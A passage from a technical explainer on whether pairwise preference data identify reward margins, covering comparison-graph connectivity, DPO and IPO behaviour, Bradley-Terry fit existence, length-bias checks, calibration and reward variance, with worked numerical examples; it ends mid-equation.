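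$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S(h) = h^\top L h.$$

An eigenvector of $L$ is a nonzero pattern $h$ that $L$ multiplies by a single number, its eigenvalue. If we scale $h$ so that its squared entries sum to 1, the eigenvalue equals $S(h)$. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, because shifting every score equally changes no margin. The second smallest, $\lambda_2$, is the minimum of $S(h)$ over patterns scaled this way whose entries also sum to zero, which excludes uniform shifts.

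| Pairs compared | Change that is hardest to detect (A, B, C, F) | $\lambda_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–F | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0 |
| A–B, B–C and C–F | 0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65 | 0.586 |
| All six pairs | Any change that sums to zero | 4 |

On the chain, the hardest change to detect is spread over the three edges, so no single margin moves much. Longer chains tie the responses together even more weakly. For example, $\lambda_2$ is 0.121 with nine responses in a row.

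The gap between 0.586 and 4 is partly due to the last design having twice as many edges. If we weight each edge by its share of a fixed labelling budget, the values become 0.195 and 0.667. These values still overstate the practical gain, because $L$ does not account for how informative each label is. With 300 labels, the standard error of the estimated margin between A and F is about 0.39 on the chain and 0.32 with all six pairs. A beats F 95.3% of the time, so labels on that pair add little information.

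### When responses share features

The simplest reward model that scores responses by shared features of the text is linear, $r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features and $w$ a list of weights. For example, the two features might be the number of correct steps in an answer and whether it cites a source. A comparison then depends only on the dot product of $w$ and the difference between the two responses' features.

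| Response | Correct steps | Cites a source | Score with weights 1 and 0 | Score with weights 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| G | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A, B and C all cite a source, so comparisons among them can't determine the second weight. Changing it from 0 to 5 adds 5 to all three scores, which doesn't affect those comparisons. But it does affect comparisons with G, a new response that is as correct as A but cites nothing. A and G tie when the weight is 0, but A wins 99.3% of the time when it is 5.

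The general requirement is a rank condition: the feature differences of the compared pairs must span every direction in feature space. We can test it with the matrix

$$\Sigma_P = \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y'))(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y'))^\top\big],$$

which averages over the comparisons. If its smallest eigenvalue is zero, some combination of weights can change without affecting any compared margin. When labellers compare A, B and C equally often in every pair, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Comparing A with G fills the missing direction.

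A feature can vary within pairs and still fail the test. If the difference in length between two responses is always proportional to the difference in correctness, the labels determine only a combination of the two features' weights. One fitted model may then reward correctness and another length, and they will disagree about a long wrong answer. Features of the prompt alone, such as its topic, always cancel within a pair, so they contribute only to the prompt offset.

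The graph check is a special case of the rank check. If every response has its own feature, the feature differences between compared responses span everything except a uniform shift exactly when the graph is connected. For neural networks, the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters replaces the feature difference. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) uses these gradients to define which directions a pool of candidate pairs can identify when training a model with DPO.

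### One pair per prompt

In the typical dataset that Sun and colleagues describe, the comparison graph for $N$ responses consists of $N/2$ separate pairs. They note that estimating $N$ unrelated scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. For 66,000 responses, that is roughly 730,000 comparisons, ignoring constants, while the dataset would have 33,000.

A dataset with one pair per prompt can still pass the rank check, because each pair gives one equation for the same weights. The model's shared parameters then link the prompts, but sharing them is an assumption about the reward that doesn't come from the labels. Using a single weight on length, for example, assumes that labellers value length equally in a legal summary and in a joke. The joke prompt has no second pair that could conflict with the weight estimated from other prompts. A developer can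 test the assumption by collecting several pairs for each prompt in a sample and checking how well the shared model predicts them.

Likewise, a linear model can rank responses to different prompts, such as D and A, only because it can't represent the arbitrary prompt offsets that the labels allow.

### The connectivity degree

Pukdee and colleagues combine the graph check and the rank check in one number. Let $f$ and $g$ be any two rewards that the model class $\mathcal{H}$ can represent, $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ their margins, $P$ the distribution of compared pairs, and $Q$ the distribution of prompts and responses on which the reward model has to perform. The connectivity degree is

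$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g\in\mathcal{H}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_Q(f-g)}.$$

The numerator measures how much the two rewards disagree on the pairs that labellers compared, and the denominator measures how much they disagree on the responses of interest. $\operatorname{Var}_Q$ is the variance of $f-g$ among the responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts, so an offset that depends only on the prompt doesn't count as a disagreement. The infimum gives the worst case. A value of zero means that two rewards can agree, or come arbitrarily close to agreeing, on every compared pair and still differ on the responses of interest.

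Suppose there is one prompt, $Q$ is uniform, and each of the $m$ responses has its own free score. The connectivity degree is then $m\lambda_2$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian with each edge weighted by its share of the comparisons. It is 0 for the two separate pairs above, 0.78 for the chain and 2.67 for all six pairs.

For a linear model whose features average zero within each prompt, the degree is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma_Q$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ under $Q$. This quantifies the rank condition by measuring each direction relative to how much the responses of interest vary in it. If $Q$ is uniform over A, B, C and G, the degree is 0 when all labels are for pairs among A, B and C, and rises to 1.06 when a quarter of them compare A with G.

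The degree enters a bound on the error in the learned margins. Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that the class contains the true reward $r^*$ and that all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the best fit $\hat r$ to $n$ comparisons satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\Delta \hat r - \Delta r^*)^2\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{conn}}}\cdot\frac{1}{c_B}\left(\mathcal{R}_n + M_B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

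up to a constant factor. Here $\mathcal{R}_n$ measures how well the class can fit random noise, $M_B$ is the largest possible loss, and $c_B = \sigma(2B)(1-\sigma(2B))$ is the slope of the sigmoid at the largest possible margin. Halving the connectivity doubles the bound. Allowing large scores is costly too: $c_B$ is 0.105 when $B = 1$ and about 0.00005 when $B = 5$.

A learned margin has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true margin. Pukdee and colleagues use this to bound the accuracy on pairs drawn from $Q$. For any $k > 0$,

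$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(|\Delta r^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{D\cdot\text{complexity}}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}},$$

where $D$ is a constant and the complexity term is the part of the error bound that multiplies $1/\lambda_{\text{conn}}$. Large true margins raise the first term and strong connectivity shrinks the second.

They first tried this on synthetic data with 16 items and a known reward, varying how the rejected responses were chosen. Mild sampling preferences gave a connectivity of up to about 4. Choosing almost exclusively low-scoring rejected responses lowered it to 0.03, and choosing almost exclusively high-scoring ones lowered it to 0.006. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. This is expected of a worst-case quantity, because the two rewards that are hardest to tell apart may have nothing to do with the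 true one.

### Four preference datasets

Pukdee and colleagues then computed the degree for real data. For each of four datasets, they took 10,000 pairs and trained a linear reward model on frozen embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, SHP comes from Reddit discussions, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested all four models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, labelled by another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and averaged the results over five runs.

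| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP ranks last on margins and first on connectivity. It scores about four points above both safety datasets and about four points below UltraFeedback, so neither property alone predicts the order. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both, and that the safety datasets do badly because they cover too few of the distinctions that matter in general instructions.

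The pattern fits the theory, but four datasets can't establish how much each factor contributes. HH-RLHF does better than PKU-SafeRLHF on both measures but has slightly lower accuracy, although that difference is within the noise. The margins also come from the fitted models, while the bound applies to the true margins. Read as log-odds, a margin of 10.77 means odds of about 47,000 to 1 that the preferred response wins, and no noisy labeller would be that consistent.

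The connectivity values are also more useful for comparing datasets processed in the same way than as absolute measures. For a general test distribution of pairs, Pukdee and colleagues replace the denominator with the expected squared disagreement on test pairs, so identical training and test distributions should give exactly 1. But UltraFeedback scores 0.0009 on its own test distribution, and they don't explain why. Estimating covariances in thousands of dimensions from a limited sample would lower the smallest eigenvalue, and a difference in normalisation might too.

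The linear calculation can still reveal low connectivity for a large network. If the network's reward class contains the linear rewards, it includes more pairs $f$ and $g$, so its connectivity can't be higher.

### Responses that nobody compared

A language model can produce infinitely many responses, and any dataset omits almost all of them. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, argue that this undermines DPO. They state that if some response never appears in a comparison, no best fit of the Bradley-Terry model is unique.

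In DPO the scores are log ratios of probabilities, which have to sum to 1, so no score can change on its own. But one can raise the score of the unseen response and lower all the others equally. For example, suppose that $\beta = 1$, the reference model gives A, B and C 30% each and F 10%, and labellers compare only A, B and C.

| | A | B | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.599 | 0.220 | 0.081 | 0.100 |
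| Second policy | 0.067 | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.900 |

Both policies have margins of 1, 1 and 2 among A, B and C, so their DPO loss is the same. The second produces the unlabelled response, F, 90% of the time. If F's true reward is −1, the policy that maximises the original tuning objective produces it only 1.1% of the time. Hong and colleagues point out that only one of DPO's best fits can match that policy. They add that multiple fits can also arise when the comparison graph is disconnected, or when one response shared by the comparisons always wins, which sends margins towards infinity.

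Their evidence comes from mismatched responses, which are answers written for other prompts. Hardly anyone would prefer such an answer, so its true reward should be far below that of an ordinary rejected response. After DPO training, mismatched responses did not score substantially lower than rejected ones. We would expect this if the comparisons didn't constrain those scores, since a response whose probability barely changes keeps a log ratio near zero. Imperfect training or poor generalisation could produce the same result, so the experiment doesn't establish that non-uniqueness is the cause.

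Their alternative, an energy-based model, assigns each response a probability of being preferred to all others, proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. They prove that its best fit is unique, and they approximate it with a loss that contrasts each preferred response with the rejected one and several mismatched ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures win rates against GPT-4-turbo, this method had a length-controlled win rate of 19.2%, compared with 17.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, it scored 7.71, compared with 7.55 for DPO. With three rejected responses per prompt, adding eight mismatched ones raised the AlpacaEval score from 17.3% to 24.5% but lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.50 to 7.19.

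The uniqueness proof compares unlike situations, because it assumes that one knows how often each possible response is the favourite, which leaves no response out. For a finite set of responses, Bradley-Terry comparisons would also determine the reward up to an offset that depends on the prompt, if they linked all the responses in a connected graph. The practical loss again depends only on score differences among sampled responses, so it does not constrain the score of a response that never appears in it. Hong and colleagues report that mismatched responses also improved DPO, although their own method stayed ahead. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from the extra comparisons, whose outcomes they assumed rather than collected from labellers.

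Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a neural reward model trained on embeddings converges to the true reward up to an additive constant. This looks like the opposite of the previous conclusion, but the two results start from different assumptions.

| | Hong and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Can differ freely between responses | A smooth function of a known embedding, shared by all prompts |
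| Coverage | At least one response never appears | Comparisons accumulate across the distribution that generates them |
| Preference probabilities | No restriction | Seldom close to 0 or 1 |
| Fit | Exact best fit | Close to the best fit, by a network of suitable size |
| Conclusion | Several best fits | Margins converge in "a large subset of the embedding space" |

The result in the second column depends on smoothness. If an unseen response has an embedding close to those of compared responses, its reward must be close to theirs. The assumption helps much less for a response far from all of them, and the theorem controls the average error only over the kind of pairs that labellers compare, which excludes cases such as mismatched responses. Both results can therefore be true, and neither supports the claim that preference data determine the reward of every possible response up to a constant.

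Even inside the covered region, the guaranteed convergence can be slow. If we know only that the reward has a bounded slope, the main term in the error bound shrinks at best like $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, where $d$ is the embedding's dimension. With $d = 100$, halving that term takes $2^{51}$ times as many comparisons. Real rewards may be much smoother or depend on only a few dimensions, but we can't tell that from the labels alone.

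### Choosing which pairs to label

Generating responses costs less than labelling them, so a developer can choose which pairs to label to strengthen the graph. Starting from the chain A–B–C–F, adding the pair A–C raises $\lambda_2$ from 0.586 to 1, while adding A–F closes the loop and raises it to 2. If we weight each edge by how informative its labels are, the values become 0.17 with A–C and 0.19 with A–F. A–F loses most of its advantage because A beats F so often that the label adds little information. The best pairs join distant parts of the graph and have uncertain outcomes.

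Han and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. They generate a large pool of responses for each prompt and choose how to spread the labelling budget over all pairs within prompts. Their criterion gives more weight to the directions that affect the final DPO policy, whereas the connectivity degree depends only on the worst-covered direction. They prove matching upper and lower bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. They also report that their designs needed fewer labels than common selection rules on film reviews and on Anthropic's HH data.

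Better coverage can't compensate for tiny reward gaps. When Pukdee and colleagues optimised the choice of rejected responses in their synthetic task, connectivity rose at every reward scale, but accuracy improved only when the reward gaps were already large.

Labellers can also compare responses to different prompts, which adds edges that no within-prompt design can provide. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 simulated labels and used them to pick the best of 500 responses. Models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses than models trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and it mostly vanished when they were the best and worst of ten. They attribute the advantage to wider reward gaps, which lead to fewer labelling errors, but they didn't measure connectivity. The labels also came from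 an existing reward model that scores every answer on a single scale. Human labellers may find it much harder to judge whether a poem answers its prompt better than a proof answers a different prompt.

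## Recognising degenerate rewards in the learned margins

A dataset can pass the connectivity check and still produce a reward model whose margins have no usable size. Plotting the learned margins on labelled pairs held out of training is a quick way to notice this. Researchers use "degenerate" for several failures, each with its own causes and test. Margins can stay near zero, grow for as long as training continues, or follow one surface feature such as length.

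### Plotting the margins

It is better to hold out whole prompts than single pairs, because pairs from one ranking share responses. For each held-out pair, the margin $m$ is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. For a DPO-trained model, the scores are $\beta$ times the log ratios. A positive margin means that the model ranks the pair as the labeller did. The share of positive margins is the model's accuracy, and the average of $\log(1+e^{-m})$ is its loss. It helps to plot histograms of the held-out and training margins on the same axes.

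A good reward model has some negative margins because labellers sometimes pick the worse response. For example, if the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 and labellers compare each pair equally often, the margins are 1 or 2 in size, about 22% of them are negative, and the loss is 0.510. A model whose training margins are nearly all positive has also fitted the labellers' mistakes, and its held-out margins will usually extend much further below zero than its training margins.

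### Margins near zero

If every margin is zero, the model gives each label a probability of 1/2 and the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. A held-out loss close to this value can mean either that the model has learned nothing or that it has the right ranking but margins that are too small. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 for A, B and C give a loss of 0.689 but an accuracy of 78.1%, the same as the true rewards.

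One can separate these cases by multiplying all the margins by one number $k$ and choosing the $k$ that gives the lowest loss on held-out labels. Here $k = 100$ recovers the true margins, which would suggest that training stopped too early or that a penalty was too strong. If no value of $k$ brings the loss much below 0.693, the model has learned little that generalises to new prompts.

Small margins are correct when labellers are indifferent. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, report that the two responses have equal scores in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. They argue that near-even preferences lead DPO to give both responses the same reward, whatever the strength of its KL penalty, and call this underfitting. Their alternative also trains the policy to match the reward differences of a separately trained reward model. But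 the Bradley-Terry model implies a margin of zero for an even split, so a zero margin is an error only if better evidence, such as a more careful rating, shows that one response is better. Plotting near-tied pairs separately prevents them from being mistaken for a collapse of the whole model.

### Margins with no finite best value

Suppose labellers compare A with B five times. If A wins four times, the best-fitting margin is $\ln 4 = 1.386$. If A wins all five, the labels have probability $\sigma(m)^5$ under a margin of $m$. This probability keeps rising as $m$ grows, so no finite margin fits best. Even with a true margin of 1, A wins all five comparisons 21% of the time.

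In 1957, the mathematician Lester Ford found the general condition for a finite fit when each competitor has its own score. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) explains it using sports teams. Finite estimates exist exactly when you can't split the teams into two groups such that one group won every game between the groups.

*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives an equivalent condition on a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten at least once. The fit is finite and unique, up to the usual constant, when a path of arrows leads from every response to every other. Disconnected comparison graphs fail this condition, and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that connected ones can too. Connectivity depends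 only on which pairs were compared, whereas Ford's condition also depends on which response won each comparison.

For example, suppose A beats B in three of five comparisons, and each beats C five times out of five. C has no wins, so its score falls without limit, while the margin of A over B settles at $\ln(3/2) \approx 0.41$. Changing one of the 15 labels so that C beats A once makes all the margins finite, even though C has never beaten B, because arrows now lead from C to A and from A to B. The best fit then makes A and B equal, because each has won seven of its ten comparisons, and puts C $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ below them.

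Butler and Whelan also show how to test each pair of responses. If paths of arrows lead both ways between two responses, the fitted win probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a path leads only from the first to the second, the fitted probability that the first wins is 1. If no path leads either way, every probability fits equally well. This last case can occur in a connected graph. Suppose A beats both B and C every time and nobody compares B with C. The comparisons link B and C through A, but we can't tell from the labels which of them is better.

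More labels per pair make an infinite fit less likely. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses the fact that the fit is finite if the graph is connected and both responses in every compared pair have won at least once. With $n$ responses and at least $L$ labels on each compared pair, both conditions hold with probability at least

$$1 - n(n-1)\left(\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\right)^L,$$

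provided that the graph is connected. Here $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest strength $e^r$ to the smallest. For A, B and C it is $e^2 = 7.4$, and the bound reaches 95% at 38 labels per pair.

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so if a model could score each response independently, every margin would be infinite. Sharing features between responses prevents this only if the model can't order all the training pairs correctly. When a network with a linear final layer does order them all correctly, doubling that layer's weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss further. A training accuracy of 100% is therefore a sign that the labels don't determine the size of the margins. This may be why the linear reward models that Pukdee and colleagues trained had average margins of around 11.

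### Penalties and training time

In practice, margins stay finite because developers penalise large values or stop training. If all five labels on A and B favour A, and developers add the penalty $\frac{w}{2}m^2$ to the summed loss, the best margin $m$ solves $5\,\sigma(-m) = wm$.

| Penalty weight $w$ | Margin if A wins 4 of 5 | Margin if A wins 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
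| 0.001 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| 0 | 1.4 | No finite value |

Once the penalty is weak, reducing it further hardly changes the margin with four wins, but with five wins each tenfold cut adds about 2. Five wins in a row are some evidence against very small margins, since a true margin below 0.2 would produce them less than 5% of the time. But they set no upper limit, so the penalty determines the size of the learned margin.

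Stopping early has a similar effect. Suppose gradient descent moves the margin directly, starting from zero and with no penalty. If A wins every comparison, the margin grows at the rate $\sigma(-m)$, and after training time $t$ it satisfies

$$m + e^m = t + 1.$$

The margin is 2.2 at $t = 10$, 4.6 at $t = 100$ and 6.9 at $t = 1{,}000$. Each tenfold increase in training time adds about $\ln 10 = 2.3$. A neural network's margin may grow at a different rate, but plotting it at several checkpoints reveals the same symptom, continued growth long after accuracy has levelled off.

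### Certain preferences in DPO

In DPO, unbounded margins directly affect which responses the language model produces. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) analyse this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, using a general objective in which the policy maximises the average of $\Psi(P(y \succ y'))$ minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model, where $\Psi$ is a non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\Psi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, this objective has the same optimal policy as DPO.

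The log-odds of a win rate have no upper limit. Raising the win rate from 50% to 73.1% adds 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so the KL penalty stops working and the best policy never produces the losing response, however large $\beta$ is. Azar and colleagues note that small samples can show a 100% win rate even when the true rate is 80%. With five labels, all of them favour the better response 33% of the time.

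*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* tests this on three responses with one label per pair, where one response beats both others. DPO gave the winner all the probability at every value of $\beta$ tested. The paper suggests that explicit reward models suffer less from this problem because developers regularise them, which leaves them underfitted, but it doesn't measure this effect.

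Identity preference optimisation (IPO) keeps margins finite by replacing the log-odds with the win rate, which can't exceed 1. Suppose that one of two responses always wins and that the reference model gives each 50%. The best IPO policy then produces the winner 62.2% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$. In training, the IPO loss pulls the margin of every labelled pair, measured as $\beta$ times the difference in log ratios, towards 1/2. These margins are not log-odds, and their typical size comes from the loss function, so a narrow peak at 1/2 in a histogram of IPO margins is not evidence that all the pairs differ equally in quality.

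Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, study data in which each response appears in only one pair. Assuming that the model can adjust the probability of each response separately, they prove that DPO's margins go to infinity for every $\beta$. A policy minimises the loss when the rejected responses have a probability approaching zero and the preferred ones have any positive probability. The loss is thus equally low whether the policy produces mostly preferred responses or mostly text that appears nowhere in the data.

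Fisch and colleagues also analyse a toy language model that chooses each word independently. If, for example, the model starts with four equally likely words and is trained to prefer "good clear answer" to "good vague answer" with $\beta = 1$, only the scores of "clear" and "vague" change. By the time the margin reaches 6, the probability of the preferred answer has fallen from 1.6% to 0.2%, while "clear clear clear" has a probability of 75%. A model can therefore be useless despite an excellent margin, so developers inspecting DPO should plot the log-probabilities of the preferred responses alongside the margins.

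Fisch and colleagues propose distillation as one remedy. Developers train an explicit reward model, then fit the policy's margins to that model's margins by least squares. The targets are finite, so the policy's margins are too, but their size now depends on how developers regularised the reward model.

A pessimistic version of DPO adds a penalty of weight $\gamma$ on policies that give low probability to responses the reference model would produce. In a simplified analysis of one pair, which holds the preferred response's probability fixed, the best margin is $\ln(\beta/\gamma - 1)$, so the developer's settings again determine the margin. It is 2.2 when $\beta/\gamma = 10$ and 4.6 when $\beta/\gamma = 100$.

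A positive DPO margin means that training moved the policy towards the preferred response, relative to the reference model, but the policy may still favour the other one. Suppose $\beta = 1$, the reference model is 99 times as likely to produce B as A, and the true margin of A over B is 1. A policy with this margin is still about 36 times as likely to produce B as A. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a policy undesirable if it improves on the reference model but still favours the rejected response, and they add constraints to exclude such policies.

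Yang and colleagues also conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model have different objectives in such cases, which seems too strong. Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimal policy whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimiser, and their proof doesn't require the reference model to favour the better response. Reinforcement learning would also leave B ahead here, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The example shows the strength of the KL penalty rather than an error in the margin.

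Noiseless preferences can give information about the size of reward margins if something else fixes the scale. In *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) consider rewards equal to the log-density of a known family of distributions, such as a normal distribution with an unknown mean. Each noiseless preference between two samples shows which side of their midpoint the mean is on. With $n$ labelled pairs, the error shrinks like $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the samples alone. An ordinary reward model has no known family to fix the scale.

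### Margins that follow length

Margins can also have a plausible size and still reflect only one surface feature. To check for length, let $d_i$ be the difference in length between the two responses in pair $i$, taken in the same order as the margin $m_i$, and regress the margins on the length differences. Swapping the two responses reverses both signs, so the regression needs no intercept:

$$b = \frac{\sum_i m_i d_i}{\sum_i d_i^2}, \qquad R^2 = \frac{\big(\sum_i m_i d_i\big)^2}{\sum_i m_i^2\,\sum_i d_i^2}.$$

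The slope $b$ is the reward per unit of length, and $R^2$ is the share of the squared margins that length accounts for.

This check needs pairs in which the longer response is not the better one. Suppose responses A, B and C have 300, 200 and 100 words. A model that rewards quality and a model that rewards length can then both give them rewards of 2, 1 and 0, with an $R^2$ of 1 in each case. A padded copy of C that has 300 words and is no better than C distinguishes the two models, because the length model gives it 2 and the quality model gives it at most 0.

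| Pair | Length difference (hundreds of words) | Margin if the model judges quality | Margin if the model counts words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A over C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A over padded C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B over padded C | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| C over padded C | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Over all six pairs, $R^2$ is 0.21 for the model that judges quality and still 1 for the model that counts words.

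A high $R^2$ isn't necessarily a fault, because labellers may prefer longer answers. We can compare the model with its labellers by fitting a logistic regression on the length difference twice, once to the held-out labels and once to the model's predicted probabilities. A much steeper slope for the model means that it exaggerates the labellers' preference. If the model's accuracy on pairs of equal length is close to 50%, it has learned little besides length.

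Fisch and colleagues tested how length bias in the data affects the final policy. They relabelled pairs of summaries with an "oracle" reward model so that they knew the reward behind the labels. The longer summary won 61% of the time. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. When it won at most half the time, distillation produced policies with a higher oracle reward than DPO or IPO did.

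The best method in that range was generally an ensemble of five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases. On helpfulness data with no added bias, the ensemble's advantage was small. A judge model preferred the ensemble's answers 49.7% of the time and DPO's 46.9%. Nath and colleagues object that a suitable ensemble takes care to build, which limits the method's practical use. The ensemble also varied the same feature that the experiment had biased, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle a bias that nobody suspects. The regression check has the same weakness, because someone has to choose the feature.

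### Comparing margins with held-out labels

The width of the margin histogram depends on the penalty, the training time and the choice of pairs, so a wide histogram is not evidence that the data identify the reward. For example, if A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, comparing only A with B and B with C gives margins of 1, while comparing only A with C gives margins of 2.

Under IPO, even an extra label that agrees with the rest can shrink the margins. Fisch and colleagues consider a chain in which each response beats the next. With three responses and two labels, IPO puts the top and bottom responses two units apart. Adding the label that the top response beats the bottom one reduces the gap to 4/3 units. The histogram also does not show missing comparisons, so the connectivity check comes first.

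Held-out labels provide an independent check on the size of the margins. If the model is calibrated, its predicted probabilities match the observed label frequencies. One can test this by grouping held-out pairs by absolute margin and counting how often labellers chose the higher-reward item in each group. In a histogram of the chosen item's reward minus the rejected item's, the bar at $+m$ should be $e^m$ times as tall as the bar at $-m$. Among 1,000 pairs with a margin of about 3, labellers should therefore choose the lower-reward item in about 47. If they choose it in 269, the label frequencies correspond to a margin of 1, and the model's margins for these pairs are three times too large.

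The multiplier $k$ from the test for small margins also corrects overconfidence, if all the margins are too large by the same factor. A best $k$ well below 1 means that the margins are too large. A single multiplier can't correct a model that makes some margins too large and others too small.

A useless reward can still be well calibrated. If the order of the two responses is random, a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated, so calibration is only informative alongside accuracy or loss. Calibration also only describes averages across pairs. If labellers prefer the first response 60% of the time in one pair and 90% of the time in another, a model that predicts 75% for both is calibrated over the two. Its margin is 1.10 for both pairs, but the true margins are 0.41 and 2.20. Detecting this error requires repeated labels on the same pair.

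Large margins are especially hard to check. Margins of 5 and 10 correspond to win rates of 99.3% and 99.995%, so distinguishing them takes at least hundreds of labels. To avoid the same difficulty in their theory, Yang and colleagues have to assume that the slope of the sigmoid stays above some minimum. This lets them infer from a small gap in training loss that a policy's log-probability differences are close to the best ones. The same slope appears in the error bound of Pukdee and colleagues. At large margins it is so small that even large errors in the margin barely affect the loss.

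### Reward variance and policy training

The size of the margins also affects how quickly a policy learns from the reward. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ that the policy $\pi$ generates independently for one prompt,

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

The variance of the reward is therefore half the mean squared margin, and the prompt offset has no effect on it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance makes the training objective flat. The policy then improves very slowly, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. A less accurate reward model with higher variance can train the policy faster.

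A policy with a separate adjustable score for each response shows why. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the score of response $y$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big),$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. If the policy produces A, B and C equally often, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give gradients of 0.33, 0 and −0.33. Dividing the rewards by 100 divides the gradients by 100. Multiplying the rewards by 100 again would restore them, although it would also make the KL penalty relatively weaker unless the developer raised $\beta$ as well.

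The variance also depends on the policy. A policy that produces B 98% of the time, and A and C 1% of the time each, has gradients of only 0.01, 0 and −0.01 under the original rewards. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model that works well for one language model can give low variance, and so slow training, with another. Developers should therefore measure the variance on responses from the policy they intend to train, since margins on the preference dataset may come from quite different responses.

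High reward variance makes training faster, whether or not the reward is correct. If a policy produces A, B, C and the padded copy of C equally often, the reward based on quality and the reward based on word count both have a variance of 0.69.

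## Estimating the true margins from repeated labels

Repeated labels on the same pair can reveal errors that a calibration check averages out, because they provide an estimate of the pair's true margin without a reward model. Three or four labels are too few to estimate a single margin well, but the label counts from thousands of pairs still give some information about the distribution of true margins.

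### One label per pair

Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers the first response in a pair. If the order of the two responses is random, $p$ averages 1/2 over the dataset. With one label per pair, we can estimate only this average. The true margins are all zero if labellers flip a coin every time, and all infinite if they always recognise the better response, but in both cases labellers choose the first response in half the pairs.

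A reward model can learn more from single labels because it pools similar pairs. If it predicts 70% of held-out labels correctly, the better response must win at least 70% of the time on average. But low accuracy may come from either noisy labels or a weak model.

### What several labels per pair reveal

Suppose $k$ randomly chosen people label each pair independently, and let $X$ be the number who prefer the first response. Across the dataset,

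$$\Pr(X = h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{k}{h}\,p^h(1-p)^{k-h}\right],$$

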